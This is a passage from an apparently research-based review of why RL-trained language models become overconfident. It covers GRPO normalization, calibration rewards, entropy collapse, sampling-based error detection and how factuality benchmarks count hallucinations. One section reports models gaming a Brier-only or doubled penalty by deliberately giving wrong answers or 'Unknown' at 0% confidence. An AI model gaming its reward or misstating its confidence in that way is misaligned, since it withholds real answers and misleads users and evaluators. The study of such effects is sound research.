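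Three experiments that trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a correctness-only reward allow a similar comparison. They appear in *RL-ARC*, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table adds the ECE to the accuracy. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is higher than the average otherwise.

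| Experiment | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA (training domain) | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| | Six other tests | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |
| *RL-ARC* | Mathematics (training domain) | 56% → 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 98% → 99% |
| | Reasoning and factual questions | 51% → 47% | 0.34 → 0.48 | 85% → 95% |
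| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics (training domain) | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 94% → 96% |
| | General reasoning | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 92% → 95% |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics (training domain) | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 91% → 91% |
| | Programming | 46% → 50% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 87% → 81% |

Calibration improved in the training domain in all four experiments. Outside that domain, it got worse in three, where accuracy was flat or fell, and improved in the fourth, where training on mathematics also made the model better at programming. Stated confidence rose most clearly in *RL-ARC*, by about 10 points on unfamiliar questions, while accuracy dropped by 4 points. In most other rows, stated confidence was already high and changed by only a few points.

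The experiments also give conflicting results on whether training makes stated confidence more informative. Fan and colleagues trained with three random seeds and found that the AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues found that it fell with the same model and collection of training problems.

### Overconfidence before training

Much of the overconfidence exists before these experiments begin. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and most stated values were near the top of the scale for both wrong and right answers. These models had already been through several stages of training, so earlier reinforcement learning could have caused the overconfidence. But Damani and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, and its average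 confidence was also high, at about 93%.

A correctness-only reward does not correct this habit. Tan and colleagues compared it with rewards that also score stated confidence, using three models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. Models trained on the correctness-only reward were generally the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on one mathematics dataset, where many badly formatted replies distorted the results.

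Some of the other rewards in the comparison are designed to favour overconfidence. Under one of them, a model that is right half the time loses an average of 0.022 points by claiming 70% and 0.032 by claiming 30%, so a model unsure of its chances should err upwards. The correctness-only reward doesn't favour overconfidence, yet it produced more of it, probably because it doesn't penalise errors in stated confidence at all, while the rewards that favour overconfidence still penalise large ones. Since the comparison is between rewards, it doesn't show whether correctness-only training raised confidence above its starting level.

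A correctness-only reward can also raise stated confidence indirectly. Standard GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage, including the tokens that state the confidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with an average confidence of 80% when it is right and 70% when it is wrong, for an overall average of 75%. If training raises the share of right replies to 60%, the average confidence rises to 76%, even though the reward doesn't depend on confidence.

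This effect can't by itself make a model more overconfident on the questions it practises. In the example, accuracy rises by 10 points and confidence by 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 16. Confidence could rise as fast as accuracy only if the model stated 100% whenever it was right and 0% whenever it was wrong. On other subjects, though, the model might state higher confidence without becoming more accurate, which would fit the pattern in the table. None of these experiments isolates the effect. The effect also can't directly explain the result of Damani and colleagues, whose binary-reward model never stated a confidence during training.

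### Overconfidence from GRPO itself

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced overconfidence to a different source, the training algorithm. Their models forecast whether an event would happen. A model that gave the event a probability q received a reward of ln q if it happened and ln(1 − q) if it didn't. The average reward is highest when q is the true probability.

In Bereket and Leskovec's first test, 10,000 simulated questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". A very simple model learned to choose a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. After training with GRPO, it forecast 99% wherever the true chance was above one half and 1% wherever it was below, with an ECE of 0.239. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the ECE fell to 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

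In the second test, which used real laboratory data, Qwen3-4B forecast whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. The ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy, with each forecast rounded to yes or no, was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the problem. The researchers evaluated the GRPO model late in training, after its validation score had started to fall, to see where it would end up. A developer who kept the best-scoring version might have seen less overconfidence.

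An example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and a group of forecasts is split evenly between 70% and 90%. The table gives the rewards and the advantage of the 90% forecast with and without the division.

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens (70% of the time) | −0.36 | −0.11 | +0.13 | +1 |
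| Event doesn't happen (30%) | −1.20 | −2.30 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | −0.61 | −0.76 | −0.08 | +0.40 |

The reward penalizes overconfidence with a large loss in the rare case where the event doesn't happen. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks that loss to the same size as the small gain in the common case. Training then favors the 90% forecast because it scores better more often, and it would favor 99% over 70% for the same reason.

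The distortion is weaker in groups with more varied forecasts. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that it almost disappears when forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%. When forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more if the event doesn't happen, so dividing by that variation reduces the penalties in those cases most. This makes forecasts more overconfident, which strengthens the distortion further.

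In these experiments the overconfidence came from the algorithm, since the reward discouraged it. It is less clear how much of the overconfidence in ordinary RLVR this explains. The distortion acts through a reward that depends on the stated probability, and a right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on it. All the forecasts in a group also concerned the same event, whereas a model's replies to a mathematics problem can contain different answers, some right and some wrong. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both left out the division, and their models trained only on correctness were still overconfident. The finding matters most for developers who add a confidence reward to standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that the division would have a similar effect with the Brier score, though they didn't train a model with that score.

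### Rewards that score confidence

Rewards that score stated confidence provide a control, because they can show whether reinforcement learning still produces overconfidence when the reward discourages it. The best known is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues proposed. It subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

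p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model controls q, and its average penalty is smallest when q = p. If the model has a 40% chance of being right, it loses an average of 0.24 points when it outputs a confidence of 40% and 0.59 when it outputs 99%.

A model whose stated confidence equals its probability p of being right receives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right receives 0.64 on average and one with a 40% chance receives 0.16, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

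The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other tests, while the model trained with the binary reward had 0.37 and 0.46. Both started from the same pretrained model and used the same algorithm and questions. RLCR also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, so the researchers tested the reward and the analysis separately. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 on the other tests without the analysis, while adding the analysis to the binary-reward model lowered its ECE only to 0.34 and 0.39. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. But even the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers on unfamiliar questions.

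A reward for accurate confidence has limited effect on a model that starts out nearly always stating high confidence, because training can adjust only the numbers the model actually produces. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B kept using a few high values throughout RLCR training. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. When they first fine-tuned the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, its ECE after the same RLCR training was 0.09 in mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, compared with 0.14 and 0.31 without the fine-tuning.

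The balance between the correctness reward and the Brier penalty also matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also tried keeping the correctness reward but doubling the Brier penalty. A model that honestly reports its chance p of being right then earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below 50%, while a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

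On a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, accuracy under the doubled penalty was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the correctness-only reward. Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence under rewards that made this strategy worthwhile. The doubled penalty in effect rewarded the model for abstaining when its chance of being correct was below 50%. The model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers on the mathematics dataset DeepMath, but its accuracy hardly changed on BigMath, another mathematics dataset.

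### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR's reward is highest for a model that gives its most likely answer and states its confidence honestly. Ma and colleagues argue that training for correct answers and honest confidence at once still creates a conflict. Each goal has a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model improves that goal most. Ma and colleagues prove that the two gradients partly oppose each other when the model is overconfident and its right replies to a question tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

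The earlier example meets both conditions. The model was right 50% of the time, with an average confidence of 75%. Making correct replies more common raised its average confidence to 76%, so its calibration got worse relative to a target of 50%.

But the proof keeps that target fixed, even though the same step raised accuracy to 60%. If the target moves with accuracy and the error is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, the same calculation gives the opposite sign, so improving accuracy also improves calibration. The conflict also depends on the difference in confidence between right and wrong replies, so it disappears for a model that always states 100% confidence. The theorem is compatible with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which is about the best possible model, not the steps towards it.

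As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the solution only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration. A model trained with their method, DCPO, answered 60.8% of the mathematics questions correctly, with an expected calibration error of 0.128. With GRPO, the model answered 60.4% correctly when it didn't have to state a confidence.

Measurements of RLCR's cost vary:

| Experiment | Model | Correctness-only accuracy | RLCR accuracy |
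|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| *RL-ARC*, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| *RL-ARC*, mathematics | Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% |
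| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 55.3% |

Ma and colleagues emphasize a drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Over all five of their tests, the gap is 0.9 points when both models state a confidence. Having to state one lowers the GRPO model's score by 3 points. Only the Llama model shows a large loss in the table. Four experiments with Qwen3-8B range from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 1.1, so details of the training probably matter more than any unavoidable conflict.

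Tan and colleagues' comparison supports this. Most rewards that gave no incentive for deliberate errors produced models about as accurate as the correctness-only reward did. The main exception was a reward with especially heavy penalties for overconfidence, which reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

Calibration may help a model learn to solve problems. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to express its confidence through the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of a written number. They then gave more weight in training to replies whose outcomes differed most from that confidence, such as confident mistakes. In a single run, mathematics accuracy was 75.3% with this weighting and 72.1% without it.

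## Loss of output variety during training and sampling-based uncertainty

A model's stated confidence is of little use if it is 95% for nearly every answer. Users can also look for doubt by asking the same question several times. Asking DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly for one person's birthday, for example, produced three different dates. But RLVR tends to make a model's outputs more alike, and if its wrong answers also become more alike, asking repeatedly will expose fewer of them.

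### How repeated answers reveal doubt

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. It works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but in ordinary prose "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if a language model judged that each implied the other. In the simplest version of their method, the entropy is

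−Σ p ln p,

where p is each group's share of the samples and the sum runs over the groups. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing.

Suppose a model's answers to a question fall into three groups with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, and training sharpens them to 98%, 1% and 1%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms) | 0.94 | 0.11 |
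| Chance that two samples disagree | 56% | 4% |
| Chance that ten samples all agree | 0.6% | 82% |

The model has become more reliable if the favoured answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, the samples no longer show the error by disagreeing, and a rule that abstains whenever two samples disagree would almost never apply.

When the right answer appears among the samples for a training question, the reward works against a wrong answer reaching a 98% share. A wrong answer is therefore more likely to reach that share on questions outside the training set, if sharpening carries over from one question to another.

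Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which predate today's reasoning models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The method is designed to detect errors that vary arbitrarily from sample to sample. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat with confidence. Sampling therefore already missed consistent errors before RLVR, and RLVR may cause it to miss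 more.

### The fall in policy entropy

Researchers who train these models usually track a different quantity, policy entropy. At each point in a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy of those probabilities is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one is almost certain. Policy entropy is the average of this entropy over all the tokens in a set of sampled replies.

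Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured it while training 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. It fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The two were so closely linked that a simple formula fitted every run:

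R = −a e<sup>H</sup> + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. When the entropy runs out, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the formula predicted the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps to within about one percentage point.

Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for reward, but they caution that it may not be universal, and later experiments show that a model can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Jin, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that kept its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME still rose, and went higher than in a run without the bonus. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found no consistent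 accuracy ranking among runs with very different entropy. The formula seems to describe training in which nothing controls entropy.

To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues derived an approximation for how one training step changes entropy:

change in H ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA),

where π is the probability of an output, A is its advantage, η is the learning rate, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy falls when the outputs that score well are the ones the model already favours. Take a model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. If the common answer is right, training moves the split further from even and entropy falls. If the rare answer is right, training moves the split towards 50–50, so entropy at first rises. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher on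 easier problems. Much of the lost entropy therefore probably came from problems where the model's favourite answer was already right, which is harmless on those problems.

The training algorithm can further reduce output variety. PPO and GRPO limit how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates, usually to 20% above or below its old value. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this limit holds back rare tokens much more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. In ByteDance's first GRPO runs, entropy dropped quickly and some groups of samples became nearly identical. DAPO's remedy, Clip-Higher, raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and left the lower limit unchanged. Entropy recovered, and AIME accuracy rose from 36% to 38% when this change was added to the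 recipe.

Other remedies act on the covariance directly. Cui and colleagues held back updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software verl, this improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *What Broke & Why* reports that one version of this method slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it in every run.

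### What the binary reward requires

Ma and colleagues argue that the loss of variety follows from the training objective. According to their Proposition 4.1, any policy that maximizes the binary reward puts all its probability on a single correct output, unless training explicitly rewards entropy.

As stated, the proposition is false. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct outputs. If a problem has one solution by algebra and another by listing cases, a model that always uses algebra scores 1, and so does a model that uses each method half the time. Ma and colleagues rely on a linear programming theorem that guarantees at least one optimum is a single output. The theorem doesn't rule out other optima, and every mixture of correct outputs is also an optimum, so a model can maximize the reward without collapsing to a single output.

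The proposition also wouldn't establish overconfidence, because a model that always gives the same correct output is right to be certain. Ma and colleagues address this by arguing that a model with extreme probabilities on its training questions will also have them on very similar questions, including some with a different correct answer. That is plausible for small changes to a question, but the argument doesn't establish how similar the questions must be.

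The training dynamics can supply the missing push towards collapse. In the simplified model that Cui and colleagues analyse, each training step changes an output's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 60% of the time and by listing cases 20% of the time, and gives a particular wrong solution the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, so each correct method has an advantage of 0.2. The score increase is then proportional to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for algebra and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for listing cases. Algebra was already three times as common, and each such step widens its lead, although both methods earn the same reward.

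Jin and colleagues found evidence for this kind of account. Tokens with positive advantages caused most of the fall in entropy, and reweighting those tokens during training let the researchers control entropy. When the limits on updates were changed with Clip-Higher, entropy rose during training, although the reward was the same.

### Varied reasoning, uniform answers

In the algebra example, the model loses variety in its method, but both methods lead to the same answer, so the loss doesn't affect a user who compares final answers. A model can also reason in many different ways yet always arrive at the same wrong number. Policy entropy doesn't distinguish these cases because it counts every token, including choices of phrasing.

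Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured the two kinds of variety separately, as the entropy of the tokens and the entropy of the final answers. They took 32 samples per mathematics problem from several models before and after RLVR. The table shows two of the models, ProRL and DAPO-32B. ProRL is a small model trained for an unusually long time with several measures to sustain entropy. DAPO-32B was trained with the *DAPO* recipe.

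| | ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.5% → 65.4% | 43.0% → 61.3% |
| Token entropy | 0.44 → 0.52 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Final-answer entropy | 1.30 → 0.66 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Token entropy rose in both models while the entropy of their answers fell by half or more. In three other models, both kinds of entropy fell. Restoring policy entropy therefore doesn't necessarily restore disagreement among answers.

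Part of the narrowing comes from improved accuracy. As a model gets more problems right, more of its samples share the correct answer, so answer entropy falls even if the remaining errors are as scattered as before. Wu and colleagues also counted all unfinished replies as one answer, so a change in how often a model finishes would affect their entropy figure. To find out whether disagreement among samples has become a weaker sign of error, researchers need to know how varied the wrong answers are.

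### Problems solved over many attempts

A related dispute concerns correct answers that a model rarely gives. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training cuts that 2% to 0.1%, the 92% drops to 12%.

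Models trained with RLVR beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate such results, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but that the model loses some solutions it had produced only occasionally.

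Wu and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on each problem, allowing up to 16,384 attempts. The second version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model never did, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved, keeping 93% of the starting model's successes. Two models with 14 billion parameters kept about 99% of their starting models' successes. On one puzzle task that involves counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with a single attempt and only 30% with 1,024, while the starting model's rate rose from 4% to 40%.

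The losses may not be inherent in training. Wu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Minerva score at 256 attempts from 63% to 67%, while RLVR on the same dataset lowered it from 63% to 55%. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to a limit of reinforcement learning itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model.

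This debate has only limited bearing on hallucination. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts would almost never show up among ten samples, so losing it does little to weaken sampling as a warning of errors. Ten samples reveal uncertainty mainly when the model gives alternative answers fairly often, and an alternative can serve as a warning even if it is also wrong.

### Whether agreement still detects errors

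Few published experiments measure how well agreement or semantic entropy detects errors before and after RLVR. The closest test, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), compares each of two Qwen3 models with its reasoning switched on and off, taking eight samples per mode for each of 1,171 problems. The first five rows of the table give the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem are identical. The last two give the AUROC for using agreement to predict whether an answer is right.

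| Reasoning off → on | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, identical errors | 38% → 51% | 30% → 49% |
| AIME, identical errors | 14% → 26% | 10% → 19% |
| AMC, identical errors | 22% → 25% | 16% → 59% |
| GPQA Diamond, identical errors | 65% → 77% | 61% → 74% |
| MMLU-Pro, identical errors | 60% → 75% | 59% → 77% |
| MATH-500, AUROC of agreement | 0.952 → 0.918 | 0.956 → 0.939 |
| Other four tests, AUROC of agreement | 0.869 → 0.805 | 0.893 → 0.830 |

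In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers to the same problem matched each other more often with reasoning than without. The large jump on AMC is unreliable because only seven problems had enough errors in both modes. Reasoning makes a model more accurate, so the remaining errors might come from harder problems or ones with a particular trap. But the pattern held in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without.

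Agreement became a slightly worse detector of errors, though still a good one. The decline is uncertain because it appeared on only three of the five individual tests. In Althoubi's comparison of all eight models in the study, agreement worked very slightly better in the reasoning models, which included two versions of Olmo 3 Think that had been through RLVR. The entropy of the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in every model, while the AUROC for the entropy of the answer's tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 across tests within a single model.

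Reasoning also left fewer errors to detect, reducing the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14% on average. A user of the reasoning mode would therefore see fewer wrong answers, but a wrong answer would be more likely to recur when the user repeated the question.

Both modes use the same trained model, so the experiment isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning, not the effect of RLVR. Training could have made errors more uniform in both modes, and this comparison wouldn't detect it.

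Results from models without extended reasoning show that agreement between samples can be an unreliable sign of correctness for other reasons too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Althoubi notes that students had submitted the runs without recording the exact model versions, so the figure is approximate. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement. Althoubi also cites a 2025 experiment by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors repeated in all fifteen samples. The low figure is almost guaranteed, because semantic entropy measures disagreement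 and can't flag an error that every sample repeats.

The available comparisons of models before and after RLVR use token probabilities, and their results conflict. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probability of both right and wrong replies and narrowed the gap between them. It narrowed more when they lowered entropy further and less when they kept entropy higher, which suggests that the loss of entropy contributed. Ma and colleagues found that AUROC fell in mathematics, as the previous section described, but rose on all three programming tests, from 0.66 to 0.79 on one of them. Neither group tested whether repeated samples disagreed less often on the questions the model got wrong.

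## Factuality tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately

Most users of a released model don't have the access or time to compare token probabilities or repeated samples. A simpler check is to ask the model each factual question once and count its wrong answers and abstentions separately. The counts show how often the model answers wrongly when it could have declined, but they don't show why it does so.

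### How SimpleQA grades a reply

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, each with a single answer that doesn't change over time. OpenAI kept a question only if two people independently reached the same answer and at least one of four replies from its models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. This selection makes the questions harder than ordinary ones and favours those that GPT-4 had answered falsely. SimpleQA error rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in everyday use.

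A language model compares each reply with the reference answer and gives one of three grades:

- correct, if the reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it
- incorrect, if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge
- not attempted, if it neither gives the whole reference answer nor contradicts it

One test question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names him but adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect, and one that advises the user to look it up online counts as not attempted. When OpenAI's researchers read 300 graded replies, they disagreed with the grader on two.

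Wei and colleagues summarize the grades in two percentages. "Overall correct" is the same as accuracy. "Correct given attempted" leaves out the questions the model didn't attempt. The F-score combines the two as their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower number. With c correct replies, i incorrect and n not attempted, it works out as

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n).

Tests in other languages have copied the scheme, including *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025). *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) also copies it but calls the F-score "accuracy", so its figures aren't comparable with accuracy figures from other tests.

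### One pair of models, eight measures

The first section gave OpenAI's SimpleQA results for two models. Per 100 questions, o4-mini had 24 right, 75 wrong and 1 abstention, and gpt-5-thinking-mini had 22, 26 and 52. These are the same results under eight measures:

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / all | 24% | 22% |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + i) | 24% | 46% |
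| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | c − i | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | c − 9i | −651 | −212 |
| Wrong, of all questions | i / all | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | i / (c + i) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | i / (i + n) | 99% | 33% |

o4-mini does better only on accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, o4-mini scores 24 − 75L and the newer model scores 22 − 26L. The newer model is ahead whenever L is more than 2/49, or about 0.04. o4-mini is therefore the better choice only for someone who would accept about 24 extra wrong answers to gain one extra right one. With a penalty of 1 point, both models score below a model that never answers.

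The F-score ranks the models correctly here, but it can hide large differences in errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's cleaned-up version of the test, uses the F-score as its main result. It reports F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale of 0 to 100. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and Gemini 96.9%. Subtracting accuracy from those shares gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which was 16.3% for Claude and 69.1% for Gemini. Gemini gave about four times as many wrong answers, but its F-score was almost the same because it also gave more right answers.

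The F-score also rewards some guessing. Adam Kalai, the first author of the theoretical work on guessing, pointed this out before OpenAI released the test. In response, Wei and colleagues proved that answering raises the expected F-score if the chance of being right is above 50%. Answering can also raise it when the chance is lower. Replacing an abstention with an answer adds 1 to the denominator of the formula and, if the answer has a probability p of being right, an average of 2p to the numerator. The expected ratio rises if 2p is greater than the current F-score, F, or equivalently if p is above F/2. For a model with an F-score of 0.24, the threshold is only 12%. The incentive to guess is therefore stronger for a weak model than for a strong one, although the weak model's guesses are more often wrong.

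Wei and colleagues suggest avoiding this loophole with a fixed penalty for each wrong answer. None of the models they tested would have scored above zero with a penalty of 9.

### What "hallucination rate" can mean

Each of the last three rows of the table could reasonably be called a "hallucination rate". For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the values are 26%, 54% and 33%, and published figures don't all use the same measure.

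In OpenAI's article on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. OpenAI's system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025) reports accuracy and a hallucination rate on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that draws on publicly available facts, but it doesn't give the denominator. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. On PersonQA, however, the figures for an older model, o1, are 47% and 16%, and shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%. The simplest explanation is that both figures are shares of all questions and that o1 left the other 37% unanswered. On SimpleQA, the same reading gives o4-mini an abstention rate of 1%, which matches OpenAI's later figure.

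Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, uses a different denominator for the hallucination rate on its factual test, AA-Omniscience. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't answer correctly. The denominator therefore also includes abstentions and partly correct answers, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

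| Published figure | Source | Wrong answers divided by |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect" on SimpleQA | Wei and colleagues | All questions |
| Error rate, or "rate of hallucination" | Kalai and colleagues | All questions |
| Hallucination rate on SimpleQA and PersonQA | OpenAI | Not stated, probably all questions |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | Jackson and colleagues | Questions not answered correctly |

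The share of all questions answered wrongly measures how often a user would get a false answer. The Artificial Analysis version measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right answer, so it comes closer to measuring a tendency to guess. But it can give a more knowledgeable model a higher hallucination rate. A model with 80 right answers, 15 wrong and 5 abstentions has a rate of 75%, while one with 20 right, 40 wrong and 40 abstentions has a rate of 50%, even though the second gives far more false answers.

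*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total because they add up to more than 100%. The hallucination rate covers only the 46% of questions the model didn't get right. It answered 88% of those incorrectly, or about 40% of all questions.

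### The choice of penalty

The main score on AA-Omniscience is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. Jackson and colleagues called it the Omniscience Index, and Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score. Anthropic reports a similar figure, grading replies as correct, incorrect or uncertain and subtracting the incorrect from the correct, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's internal test 100Q-Hard, the model was right on 60.1% of questions, wrong on 27.0% and uncertain on 12.9%, for a net score of 33.1.

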